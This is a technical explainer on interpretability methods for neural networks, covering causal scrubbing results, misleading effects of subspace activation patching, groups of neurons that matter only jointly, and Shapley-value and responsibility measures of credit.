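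*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tests this account on web text, at tokens after which induction is often useful. The intact model's loss there was 0.160, and running the two induction heads on unrelated text raised it to 0.213. The percentages below are shares of this 0.053 gap. The researchers scrubbed the heads' queries, keys and values separately and then together.

| What the induction heads can use | Queries | Keys | Values | All three |
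|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| 1. Also what every first-layer head takes from the current token and, for keys, the previous one | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| 2. Also the last three tokens, for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| 3. Also the full output of four first-layer heads, for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| 4. As 2, with a simplified version of three of those heads, for queries | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
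| 5. As 4, with two kinds of attention pattern for the previous token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The standard account explained the values fairly well but missed about half of what the queries contribute. First-layer heads often attend partly to the current token, which adds a transformed copy of it to the residual stream. The induction heads' queries evidently depend on both these copies and the original token. Extending the account to include the last three tokens also improved it, probably because the induction heads respond more strongly when several tokens in a row match an earlier passage.

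The third refinement added heads 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, which attend to every copy of the current token. For example, on a passage that repeats "Democratic", head 0.2 spreads its attention over all the earlier copies. The previous tests had taken the heads' attention weights from unrelated text, where the copies are in other places. Restoring the heads' full output fixed this but made the hypothesis much less specific. The researchers therefore claimed only that the three heads act as if they attended just to the current token. Attending to an earlier copy gives the same result, because every copy of a token has the same vector in the first layer. They split each head's output into this idealized part and an error term, and took the error term from unrelated text.

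The last refinement concerned head 0.0, which does not always attend to the previous token. In "I've", for example, it attends from "ve" to "I", skipping the apostrophe. Adding a rough rule to separate these cases from ordinary ones raised the combined score to 89%.

All these additions are indirect contributions, because the experiments changed only the induction heads' inputs and left the first-layer heads' direct effects on the output intact. The 54 percentage points gained since the first hypothesis correspond to a difference of about 0.03 in loss.

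### A transformer that checks brackets

The second model classifies strings of up to 40 round brackets as balanced or unbalanced. It has three layers with two attention heads each, which can attend in both directions. On random strings, of which 26% are balanced, its accuracy is 99.99% and its loss is 0.0003. Shuffling the answers gives a baseline loss of 4.30.

A string is balanced if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and if, counting from right to left, the opening brackets never outnumber the closing ones. Based on earlier work, the researchers believed that head 0.0 computes the share of opening brackets between each position and the end of the string. They believed that heads 1.0 and 2.0 then output whether the total counts are equal, and that head 2.1 outputs whether the right-to-left condition holds.

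| Hypothesis | Scrubbed loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Heads 1.0 and 2.0 report the count, and head 2.1 reports the running test | 0.52 | 88% |
| (b) As (a), but heads 1.0 and 2.0 also check that the first bracket opens | 0.30 | 93% |
| (c) As (b), with heads 1.0 and 2.0 relying only on the first bracket and on what head 0.0 writes there | 0.53 | 88% |
| (d) As (b), with head 2.1 relying on a separate check at each position | 0.97 | 77% |
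| (e) As (d), with a more accurate description of head 0.0 | 0.68 | 84% |
| (f) Both (c) and (e) | 1.22 | 72% |

The scores drop through most of the table because the claims become stricter. Hypothesis (d) was especially demanding because it let the experimenter take head 2.1's input at each position from a different string, as long as that position passed the running test. One false alarm among up to 40 positions can make the head signal that the string is unbalanced. If each position had only a 2% chance of a false alarm, a 40-bracket string would have a 55% chance of at least one.

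Part of the problem was that the account of head 0.0 was slightly imprecise. The researchers had assumed that it attends only to the current position and later ones, but it also attends slightly to earlier brackets. Including this raised the score from 77% to 84%. The researchers also had early evidence that head 1.1 detects some failures of the running test and passes this information to head 2.0. None of the hypotheses includes this indirect route, and that omission probably explains some of the remaining loss.

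The final 72% is less impressive than it sounds. A model that gave every string a 26% chance of being balanced would have a loss of 0.57, which scores 87% on this scale. The fully scrubbed model was right 82% of the time, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced", but it did worse on loss because its confident mistakes added so much to it. The baseline uses the model's own answers in a random order, so it also makes confident mistakes and has a high loss, which makes it easy for weak explanations to score well.

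### What happens to an omitted unit

Leaving a weak unit out of a hypothesis means claiming that its information is irrelevant. Causal scrubbing tests this claim together with every other omission, so effects that are barely noticeable individually can add up. In the third induction refinement, performance fell by 2, 3 and 3 percentage points when the queries, keys and values were scrubbed separately, and by 9 when they were scrubbed together. In the bracket model, hypotheses (c) and (e) had losses of 0.53 and 0.68, and their combination had a loss of 1.22, almost exactly the sum.

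Separate losses do not always sum to the combined loss. The standard account of induction lost 49, 21 and 10 points separately, a total of 80, but only 65 together. In the invented network with a backup, the combined error is larger than the sum. Calling A irrelevant produces an average error of 1 and calling its backup C irrelevant produces none, but calling both irrelevant produces an error of 2.

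Causal scrubbing can therefore reveal a dormant backup that tests of single units miss, but only if the hypothesis omits both the backup and the main unit. A hypothesis that includes the main unit, A, and omits the backup, C, passes perfectly because A keeps its proper value and C never switches on. So passing the test doesn't show that a hypothesis includes every unit that could take over after damage.

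A poor score also does not show which omission from the hypothesis caused it. To find out, the researchers studying the bracket checker compared pairs of experiments that differed only in whether they scrubbed one component. They also scrubbed one position at a time and looked for patterns in the strings with high loss. This showed that the marker at the end of the string carries information about the last bracket.

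Even a comparison of this kind can understate a unit's role. When the researchers replaced head 0.0's contribution to heads 1.0 and 2.0 with its value on a random string, the score fell only from 88% to 84%, although head 0.0 supplies the count under their explanation. The other heads still had their proper inputs, and many random strings fail both tests, so head 2.1 could still reject most unbalanced strings.

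### Gains that hide losses

A wrong hypothesis can get a perfect score if scrubbing makes the model better on some inputs and worse on others. Researchers found such cases by testing causal scrubbing on synthetic networks whose workings they knew. In one, the task was to add three digits and a final number that was either −1 or +1. The network added all four numbers and then an extra 2, so its error was always 2. The false hypothesis was that the final number is irrelevant.

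| Final number in the reference input | Final number swapped in | Error |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | 2 |
| −1 | +1 | 4 |

The four cases are equally likely, so the average error is still 2 and the hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss. In a simpler example, the task was to report whether two bits differ, but the network output the first bit. Scrubbing under the hypothesis that it outputs the second bit left the loss at 0.5. The network was already no better than chance. Cancellation is generally more likely when a model performs poorly, because scrubbing can accidentally correct more mistakes.

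The synthetic tests were also encouraging. For a network that adds four digits in a fixed order, the researchers compared all 24 possible orders. The right order had a scrubbed loss of 0, and so did the order with the first two digits swapped, because swapping them doesn't change their sum. Orders that got more of the steps wrong had higher losses.

Redwood Research had already described other ways for a false hypothesis to pass. One involves units that oppose the right answer, such as the negative name movers in GPT-2 Small. If a hypothesis omits both these units and some helpful ones, scrubbing removes the opposition, which can offset the loss of the helpful units. Another appeared in the bracket model when the researchers split head 2.1's input at each position into several parts and took the parts from different strings. This made the hypothesis stricter, so the score should not have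 improved, but it rose from 77% to 84%. Mixing the parts had diluted the false alarms, and the researchers concluded that the improvement was not legitimate.

A hypothesis can supply information that the model lacks. In Redwood Research's example, a model has to guess a bit that it cannot compute. In easy rounds, a right guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1, so the model guesses. In hard rounds, a right guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20, so the model answers "I don't know" and scores 0. The false hypothesis is that the model's output represents its guess in easy rounds and the correct answer in hard ones. Under this hypothesis, causal scrubbing replaces a hard round half the time with an easy round in which the model happened to guess the hard round's correct answer. The average score rises from 0.25 to about 2.6 because causal scrubbing uses the correct answers to choose the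 replacements.

### Scoring each input, or choosing the worst swaps

One way to avoid cancellation is to compare the loss on each input before and after scrubbing. In the addition example, the average error falls from 2 to 1 on inputs that end in +1 and rises from 2 to 3 on those that end in −1. The average size of the change is 1, which shows that the hypothesis is false. The two alternative methods in *A comparison of causal scrubbing* measure errors on each input before averaging.

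The developers preferred the average loss because an explanation need not reproduce the noise in a model's output. A score for each input would penalize a hypothesis that correctly identifies why the model succeeds but fails to predict its random errors. A hypothesis can also match every output and still be incomplete. Suppose a network adds the same signal twice and subtracts it once, and a hypothesis includes only one of the positive copies. It omits the other positive copy and the negative one. These two take their values from the same random input, so they cancel and the output is exactly right. Giving each of them a separate random input would reveal the omission.

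The other proposed remedy is an adversary who looks for mistakes in the hypothesis. In Redwood Research's version, the adversary adds claims about what matters, and these claims rule out some of the swaps. If the score then changes a lot, the original hypothesis left out something important. This would expose the bracket model's false improvement, because the adversary could require all parts of an input to come from the same string.

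It would not catch the addition example, however. Whatever the adversary adds, the remaining swaps from −1 to +1 and from +1 to −1 are equally likely, so the average error stays at 2. A stronger adversary, who can choose each swap, would always swap in +1 and raise the average error to 3. But then one unlucky swap can make a mostly correct hypothesis look terrible, and the score gives less information about how wrong the hypothesis is. In the weaker version, the adversary may also want to redraw the model's graph in a way that cannot be combined with the original hypothesis, and this problem is unsolved.

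### Different mechanisms with the same behaviour

Causal scrubbing uses the interpretation graph only to decide which inputs are equivalent. Two hypotheses that group the inputs the same way therefore permit the same swaps and get the same score. For example, a network that tests whether 1/*x* is less than 1/*y* for positive numbers gives the same answers as one that tests whether *x* is greater than *y*. If the interpretation has a single node for the whole comparison, causal scrubbing accepts either description.

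Adding intermediate nodes to a hypothesis can distinguish between methods that produce the same output. A hypothesis that a network "sorts the list" fits any sorting method, but one that specifies a particular method's partial results would fail if the network computed different ones. Writing the more specific hypothesis requires guessing which parts of the network hold those partial results.

The data can also make two different features look the same. If they always have the same value in the test inputs, as the position and token signals do in ordinary indirect object sentences, they permit the same swaps. If they agree only most of the time, the wrong one can still score well. For example, the first two bracket hypotheses differ only on strings that have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but start with a closing one. The less accurate hypothesis scored 88%, and nobody could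 tell from that score alone that it was missing something.

### Later work

A few months after publication, Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's developers, reported having become "pretty confused" about what the percentages mean. Shlegeris proposed using them to search for explanations but judging those explanations by their usefulness, for example in finding inputs that make the model fail. In a later comment on Redwood Research's post, Shlegeris said that causal scrubbing had mainly produced negative results, including mediocre scores for the indirect object circuit, and that these results had helped persuade the team to stop working on interpretability. Shlegeris also suggested that few others had adopted the method because it is awkward to implement and makes explanations look bad. Another researcher replied that the method had worked reasonably well on many very small models, including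 some that do modular arithmetic.

Recent work mostly treats causal scrubbing as a strict standard and uses other tests. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained models in which as few as one weight in a thousand is nonzero. For each of 20 simple Python coding tasks, they looked for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they replaced every unit outside it with that unit's average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss, and removing them severely damaged performance. The team acknowledges that the circuits are not fully faithful by the standard of causal scrubbing.

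One of these circuits also counts brackets, and it passed the kind of practical test that Shlegeris had recommended. The model averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text to decide whether to close a list with one square bracket or two. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute this average and make the model miss the second bracket. The complete model failed in this way, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. The test needed no artificial internal states, but it checks only the main mechanism and would probably not reveal a weak unit missing from the circuit.

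Researchers can also test explanations in settings where the right answer is known. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) studies transformers trained on sequences from a random process whose hidden states the experimenters specify exactly. It tests whether states proposed from the model's activity predict the transitions in new data and have the specific effects they should, and it compares the results with those from an untrained transformer. The same comparison would help with causal scrubbing, since a percentage is easier to interpret next to an untrained model's score.

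## Patches that create an effect the network does not have

Patching can make part of a network appear to have a role it does not have, especially when researchers patch one direction within a layer instead of the whole layer. They patch single directions because a model may spread one piece of information over many neurons. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed that such a patch can put a layer into a state that neither of the two inputs used for the patch produces. This state can change the model's answer even if the layer normally contributes almost nothing to it.

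### Two directions that do nothing separately

Let *a_A* and *a_B* be a layer's activities on inputs A and B, and let *v* be a vector of length 1. Patching from A into B along *v* gives

$$a_{\text{patched}} = a_B + (v\cdot a_A - v\cdot a_B)\,v.$$

The activity now matches A along *v* and keeps its value from B in every direction at right angles to *v*.

Suppose the activity has two coordinates and equals (2, 0) on input A and (−2, 0) on input B. The first coordinate is disconnected, meaning that it varies with the input but affects nothing later in the model. The second is dormant. It is 0 on both inputs, but the output is 3 times its value, so changing it would change the output.

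| Patch from A into B | Activity after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (−2, 0) | 0 |
| Disconnected coordinate only | (2, 0) | 0 |
| Dormant coordinate only | (−2, 0) | 0 |
| Whole activity | (2, 0) | 0 |
| Along (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 2) | 6 |
| Along (1, −1)/√2 | (0, −2) | −6 |

The two activities have projections of √2 and −√2 onto the direction (1, 1)/√2, so the patch adds 2√2 times that direction, which is (2, 2). The inputs differ only in the disconnected coordinate, but the patch moves the dormant coordinate by half of that difference. A direction that weights the two coordinates equally moves the dormant one the most.

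The other diagonal has the opposite effect, and the two cancel when the experimenter patches the whole activity. One could therefore describe this layer either as unused or as containing two signals that always cancel.

### An MLP that seems to carry the order of the names

Makelov and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2 Small on the indirect object task. They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names in the opening clause, so a successful patch would make the model choose the wrong name. They found directions with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction by gradient descent until patching along it produces the desired answer. They applied DAS at the last token, to the neurons of the layer 8 MLP and to the residual stream after layer 8. Both places lie between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, but Wang and colleagues had found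 no significant role for the layer 8 MLP.

| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers that switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0% |
| Trained MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained residual direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part the name movers ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

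Patching the whole MLP slightly raised the logit difference, but patching one trained direction inside it removed almost half. The MLP has 3,072 neurons but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 independent directions of neuron activity have no effect on its output. Without the part of the trained direction that lay in this disconnected space, the patch removed only 13.5% of the logit difference.

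The MLP's normal output also differed little between the two name orders along the direction that shifts the name movers' attention. After the patch, it differed strongly and in the opposite way. The test sentences had different names, objects and templates from the training sentences, so overfitting does not explain the result. The team found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. They expect such directions in most MLPs that lie between two communicating heads, because the MLP's input contains the information that the heads exchange and its output matrix can write in the direction that the later head reads.

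They found similar directions for facts in GPT-2 XL, where a patch could make the model output Rome as the Eiffel Tower's location. They also showed that ROME, a method for editing facts by changing an MLP's weights, is nearly equivalent to an intervention of this kind in layers 20 to 35. This would explain why earlier researchers could edit facts in layers that did not seem to store them.

### The dispute over the word "illusion"

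Makelov and colleagues call the MLP result an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They point out that a layer's normal activity nearly always varies partly in directions that the next step ignores. A direction that describes this variation well can therefore have a disconnected part too, and it isn't illusory just because it loses effect when that part is removed.

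Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network from the original paper. It turns an input *x* into three hidden numbers, (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs twice the second plus the third, which equals *x*. The third number clearly carries the signal. Patching it from a run with *x* = 5 into a run with *x* = 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. When Wu and colleagues remove the part of this direction that the output ignores, the patch raises the output only to 1.8, which is 20% of the full change.

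That figure depends on the length of the remaining vector. Makelov and colleagues rescale that vector to length 1 before patching along it, which brings the output back to 5. But their example of an illusory direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2, also gives 5 with rescaling. Without rescaling, it keeps 40% of the change, more than the true signal does. The test fails to separate the two directions in this network with or without rescaling. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the hidden coordinates makes the illusory direction the one that carries the signal. In GPT-2, a similar rotation would have to mix the MLP's neurons with the residual stream, which they consider an unnatural way to divide the model.

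Wu and colleagues also argue that a direction that switches 4.2% of answers has failed to locate anything, since DAS had reached about 85% in their own work on another model. They add that the logit difference can halve without changing an answer, for instance when a probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. This objection is weak here because the average logit difference was about 3.5, so a fall of 46.7% reduces the odds from more than 30 to 1 to about 6 to 1. Their criticism of the fact experiment is stronger. Each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts, so training may only have found a direction that produces one particular answer.

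The two sides agree about the measurements, including the low MLP accuracy, which Wu and colleagues reproduced, but they disagree about what a successful patch is evidence of. Wu and colleagues would regard a well-supported case as a discovery of "latent causal structure", something the network's weights make possible. Makelov and colleagues want to know what the network does in an ordinary run. They concede that the MLP might contain two meaningful signals that cancel, but think it unlikely that nearly every MLP between communicating heads would contain such a pair, especially since random weights give the same result. The −8% counts heavily against the claim that GPT-2 uses this MLP to transmit the order of the names, but the trained direction supports the weaker claim that someone could influence the answer from there.

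### How training inflates an effect

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, showed that the illusion is an extreme case of a more common problem. Let Δ be the difference between a site's states on two inputs, and let *w* be the gradient of the output with respect to the state. For small changes, patching along a direction *d* of length 1 has the effect

$$e(d) = (w\cdot d)(d\cdot\Delta).$$

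The effects of patching along a complete set of perpendicular directions add up to *w*·Δ, the effect of patching the whole state. One direction can have a larger effect than the whole state only if the other directions have a combined effect of the opposite sign. In the two-coordinate example, the effects are 6 and −6, which add up to 0. If instead Δ = (1, 0) and *w* = (1, 1), patching the whole state has an effect of 1, while the best single direction has an effect of 1.21 and the direction perpendicular to it has an effect of −0.21.

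DAS usually trains with cross-entropy loss, which keeps rewarding a higher probability for the desired answer. To test whether this causes the excess, Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions on 90 tasks in 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They began with the final state at the last token, where patching the whole state has the same effect as replacing the whole input. A search found a direction whose effect significantly exceeded this total effect in 1,124 combinations of task and model, and cross-entropy training exceeded it in 1,096 of them. The median effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times the total effect, depending on the model. When they trained from the same starting points with a squared error that penalized any departure from the total effect, the median departure was 3.0%, so most of the excess comes from the training objective.

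The network's geometry limits how far the objective can go. When a task has only two possible answers, the largest possible effect of one direction, relative to the whole state, is approximately

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right),$$

where *θ* is the angle between the average change in the state and the direction that the output reads. The median angle was 79.7°, which gives about 3.3. Measured before any training, this angle predicted the actual maximum to within a median of 2.1–5.6%, depending on the model.

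Tanyel and Ayvaz also patched earlier layers of six small models at 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region. DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of them, by a median of 14% of the total effect. For example, when Qwen2.5-0.5B judged a film review containing the words "I cherished it", copying the whole state at "cherished" in layer 10 moved the answer by 9% of the total effect, while patching the direction trained by DAS moved it by 86%. When the researchers froze all later attention weights, the effect of patching that direction fell to 9%, so most of it had come from making later positions attend more to "cherished".

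At 4,300 of these sites, DAS had a significant effect although the whole state had no significant positive effect, even together with one other region. These false effects were mostly small, with a median of 4% of the total effect. Training with the squared error did not remove them inside the network when the target was the total effect. The excess largely disappeared when the target was the site's own whole-state effect, but an experimenter has to measure that effect first and so already knows how large the answer should be.

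A direction can be right even if patching it has an inflated effect. Patching the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues found also has a larger effect than patching the whole state, 140.7% against 123.6%. But they had independent evidence for this direction, because the S-inhibition heads write to it and it closely matches the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive. Inflation matters most when researchers compare methods by the size of their effects. On CausalGym, a benchmark that ranks ways of locating concepts, the median score of DAS is 2.1 to 3.1 times that of whole-state patching, depending on model size.

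### States that no input produces

Interventions other than a trained direction can also produce an unnatural state. In an ICLR 2026 paper, Grant and colleagues measured a shift away from natural states under DAS, under patching with the average difference between two classes, and after reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder. The harmful shifts, which they call "pernicious", are those that activate a normally silent pathway, as noising A did in the small network with a backup.

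They built a small network in which the output alone cannot reveal the harmful case. The network assigns an input to class A if the sum of three hidden units is positive. The two natural class A inputs give sums of 0.25 and 0.5, and the two class B inputs give 0. Adding the average difference between the classes to the class B states produces sums of 0.5 and 0.25, the same values as the natural class A inputs. But in the run that gives 0.5, the whole sum comes from a unit that is silent on all four natural inputs.

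The damage may also appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the network, the same patched state gives class A until a separate context signal exceeds 0.75, and then gives a third class. An unpatched state would not give that class at such a low signal.

Whether a shift is harmful also depends on the claim being tested. Activating a silent pathway undermines a claim about how the network normally reaches class A, but not a claim that the patch can produce that answer. Grant and colleagues offer no general method for distinguishing harmful shifts from harmless ones, but they show that an extra training penalty can keep patched states closer to natural ones. On a synthetic task, the penalty reduced a measure of the distance between patched and natural states from 0.032 to 0.007 without lowering accuracy.

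Distance alone is a poor warning sign. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) modified four language models by planting pathways that stay silent on every test prompt, so they knew which patches relied on these pathways. In a task where the model chooses "he" or "she", two standard distance measures scored 0.21 to 0.46 at identifying successes through the planted pathways, worse than the 0.5 expected by chance. These successes were closer to natural states than the genuine ones. DAS also selected for the planted pathways. When the pathways pushed individual neurons outside their natural range, 81–100% of DAS's successes on this task depended mainly on them.

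### Checks on a successful patch

The check that takes the least compute is to patch the whole site. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend patching it alone and together with one other region of the same layer, then reporting the learned effect as a multiple of the larger result. They also recommend repeating the patch with attention frozen. If patching the whole site has no effect, a learned effect is not evidence that the model uses the site, although the site may still have a role that a backup or an opposing signal hides. A learned effect that matches the whole-site effect does not prove that the direction is right. In the toy network, patching the true signal, the illusory direction or the whole hidden state gives the same output of 5.

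Another check compares the patched run with natural variation, preferably in later layers rather than at the patched site. Liu and Chen force later neurons back into the range they have in natural runs with the same answer, then measure how much of the decision disappears. This worked well for identifying patches that succeeded through the pathways they had planted (0.82 to 1.00) when individual neurons left their range. It did much worse in the three larger models (0.39 to 0.70) when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural.

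In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of the successes of standard interventions relied on neurons outside their range. This is only partly reassuring, because the check covers MLP neurons at the last token and would miss most of the attention effects that Tanyel and Ayvaz found. One case in Qwen2.5-7B was suspicious. When Liu and Chen barred DAS from using both the direction it had first found and the main direction of natural variation, 49 of its 154 remaining successes on subject–verb agreement relied on out-of-range activity.

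Testing on new inputs catches a direction fitted to only one pair of facts, and varying the surrounding text may reveal a patch that works only in some contexts. But an inflated effect can also generalize to new inputs. On new templates for the indirect object task with two names, the effect measured with cross-entropy DAS still exceeded the total effect in all 13 cases Tanyel and Ayvaz tested.

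## Neurons that matter only as a group

Testing units one at a time can miss an effect that several of them share. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear case in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. After the article "an", six neurons in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14 promote words that start with a vowel. The intact model continues "Diagnostic services play an" with "essential", but when all six neurons are set to zero, its most likely next word is "crucial".

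The team measured the damage with the KL divergence, which compares the intact model's probabilities *p* with the altered model's probabilities *q*:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_v p_v\ln\frac{p_v}{q_v}.$$

The divergence is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise. It equals the altered model's average extra loss on tokens drawn at random from the intact model's predictions. The altered model typically gives those tokens about 1/147 of their original probability at a divergence of 4.99, and about 95% of it at 0.053.

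Shilov and colleagues used 8,000 prompts that end in "an" and changed only MLP neurons in the six layers, which have 86,016 in total. In two of the tests, they left four "always on" neurons unchanged, which score as important on many kinds of prompt. The intact model's top prediction had an average probability of 0.57.

| Neurons set to zero in the six layers | Median KL divergence | Average change in the top choice's probability |
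|---|---|---|
| The six neurons | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| All except the four "always on" neurons | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| All except the six and the four "always on" neurons | 0.053 | 0.08 |
| Six random neurons | Mostly near 0 | Not given |

Removing the six neurons did more damage than removing almost all the neurons in their layers. The other neurons therefore seem to push the model toward the wrong words when the six are missing, as the heads outside the indirect object circuit did when that circuit was corrupted.

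To see how the six neurons' contributions combine, the team tested every possible combination of them on 100 prompts. In each test, they left the chosen neurons unchanged and set all other MLP neurons in these layers to zero, except the "always on" ones.

| Neurons kept | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 12 | About 0.2 |
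| All except layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| Layer 14 only | 0.68 |
| All except layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

The layer 14 neuron produces most of the group's effect by itself, yet removing it does almost no damage to the model. Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting. The neurons were removed one at a time with the opposing neurons already gone, so removing one of the six might do more damage in the intact model.

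Some groups are less redundant. Another group of seven neurons copies names from earlier in the text, such as a filename. Removing one particular member raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

### Finding groups without choosing a behaviour

Shilov and colleagues did not start with the rule about "an". They ran 10 million prompts through the model and scored each neuron's effect on its top choice *ŷ* by multiplying the neuron's activation *h* by a gradient:

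$$a = \left|\,h\,\frac{\partial \ln p(\hat y)}{\partial h}\right|.$$

For each prompt, they kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each of the first 30 layers. They then linked pairs of neurons that appeared together much more often than their separate frequencies would predict. They used a standard algorithm to divide the resulting network of links into tightly linked groups, which they call communities. They ran the algorithm at six settings that favour different group sizes and kept communities of up to 128 neurons.

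Ranking neurons within each layer probably helps find redundant ones. When several neurons do the same job, a small change in one may barely affect the output, so its gradient is small. It can still rank in the top five in its layer. But the score misses some important neurons. The team checked the score against neurons in layer 18 that other researchers had identified as performing addition. The 40 top-scoring neurons included 17 of the 28 known neurons for plain addition and 14 of the 15 for questions about weekdays.

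On another 10 million prompts, the team ran three causal tests within chosen layers of each community:

- **Necessity:** zeroing the community's neurons must produce a divergence of at least 0.7, which roughly halves the typical probability.
- **Sufficiency:** zeroing all the other MLP neurons in those layers, except the "always on" ones, must produce a divergence of at most 0.2.
- **Layer necessity:** zeroing the community as well must produce a divergence of at least 0.7. Otherwise any group would pass the sufficiency test in layers that the prediction does not need.

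The six "an" neurons are sufficient only in a narrow sense. They can replace the MLPs of six layers, but predicting a word still depends on the attention heads and all the other layers.

At the loosest setting, some community passed all three tests in at least one layer on 10.3% of the new prompts. Requiring the same community to pass in at least four layers together reduced this to 8.7%, and requiring twelve reduced it to 3.3%. Communities of at most 16 neurons covered 6.7% of prompts in at least one layer. The remaining predictions may depend on larger groups, but the search may also have missed small ones, because it examined only the last token and placed each neuron in only one community at each setting.

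### Four units that keep a model fluent

Some groups of units support everything a model does. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for small sets of units whose removal makes a model incoherent. They added random noise to the input, ranked units by how much their activity changed, and set units to zero in that order until perplexity had risen at least tenfold. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the average loss, so a model that chose evenly among 18 tokens would have a perplexity of 18.

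In two Llama 3.2 models, the search stopped after four units. The team then removed every combination of the four.

| Units removed | Perplexity, 1-billion-parameter model | Perplexity, 3-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| One | 18.1–18.5 | 13.4–13.7 |
| Two | 19.0–19.7 | 13.9–14.2 |
| Three | 22.7–24.9 | 15.4–30.2 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

Perplexity exaggerates large changes because it is the exponential of the loss, but the jump is just as clear in the loss itself. In the smaller model, the increases in loss from removing each of the four neurons alone add up to 0.09, while removing all four together raised the loss by 11.4. Both damaged models do worse than guessing evenly among Llama's roughly 128,000 tokens, which would give a perplexity of about 128,000.

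This shows that the model needs at least one of the four units, but it doesn't show what they do. In three models with 70 or 72 billion parameters, removing the units that the same search had found reduced the scores on all seven benchmarks to zero. Such general damage could come from disrupting the scale of the model's activity as easily as from removing a language skill. Most of the units belong to the matrix that produces an MLP's output, so they are probably entries in the vector that the MLP adds to the residual stream, not neurons like those in the "an" group.

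### How much credit each of six voters deserves

Scores for single units can be hard to interpret when the output is overdetermined, meaning that more units are active than are needed to produce it. For example, a hypothetical network has six units and outputs 1 if at least three are active and 0 otherwise. When all six are active, removing up to three doesn't change the output, but removing a fourth changes it to 0.

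One way to divide the credit is the Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for sharing the gains of a joint effort. Start with every unit off, switch them on in a random order, and credit each unit with the change it causes. A unit's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr].$$

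Here *N* is the set of all *n* units, *S* is a set that excludes unit *i*, and *f(S)* is the output when only the units in *S* are active. A voter changes the output only if exactly two others are already on. The other five voters form 10 such pairs, each with a weight of 2!·3!/6! = 1/60, so each voter's Shapley value is 10/60 = 1/6. The six values add up to 1, which is the whole effect of switching on the group.

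Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a different measure. A unit's degree of responsibility is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other units that must change to make it decisive. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, gives the example of a candidate who wins 11–0. Five other voters would have to switch before any one vote decided the result, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. In the six-unit network, an experimenter must switch off three other units to make a given unit decisive, so each unit's responsibility is 1/4.

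The Shapley value measures a unit's share of the total effect, while responsibility measures how close the unit is to being necessary in the current state. Changing the number of votes required shows the difference:

| Active units required, out of six | Output after removing one | Shapley value of each | Responsibility of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Three | 1 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
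| Six | 0 | 1/6 | 1 |

The Shapley value is the same whether a unit is replaceable or indispensable. Responsibility distinguishes these cases, but it is not a share of a whole, since the six responsibilities in the three-vote network add up to 1.5.

Responsibility also depends on which changes an experimenter allows. In an example from *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), one voter controls eight of eleven votes and another controls three. The voter with three votes has a responsibility of 1/2, because they would become decisive if the other voter split the eight votes evenly. If votes can't be split, the voter with three is never decisive. Switching units fully on or off similarly rules out the intermediate changes that partial ablation allows.

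The measure can be applied to the "an" neurons by counting a prediction as preserved when the divergence is at most 0.2. Removing only the layer 5 neuron preserves the prediction, but removing the layer 14 neuron as well raises the divergence to 0.65. Each neuron therefore has a responsibility of 1/2 on those prompts, although removing either one alone has almost no effect.

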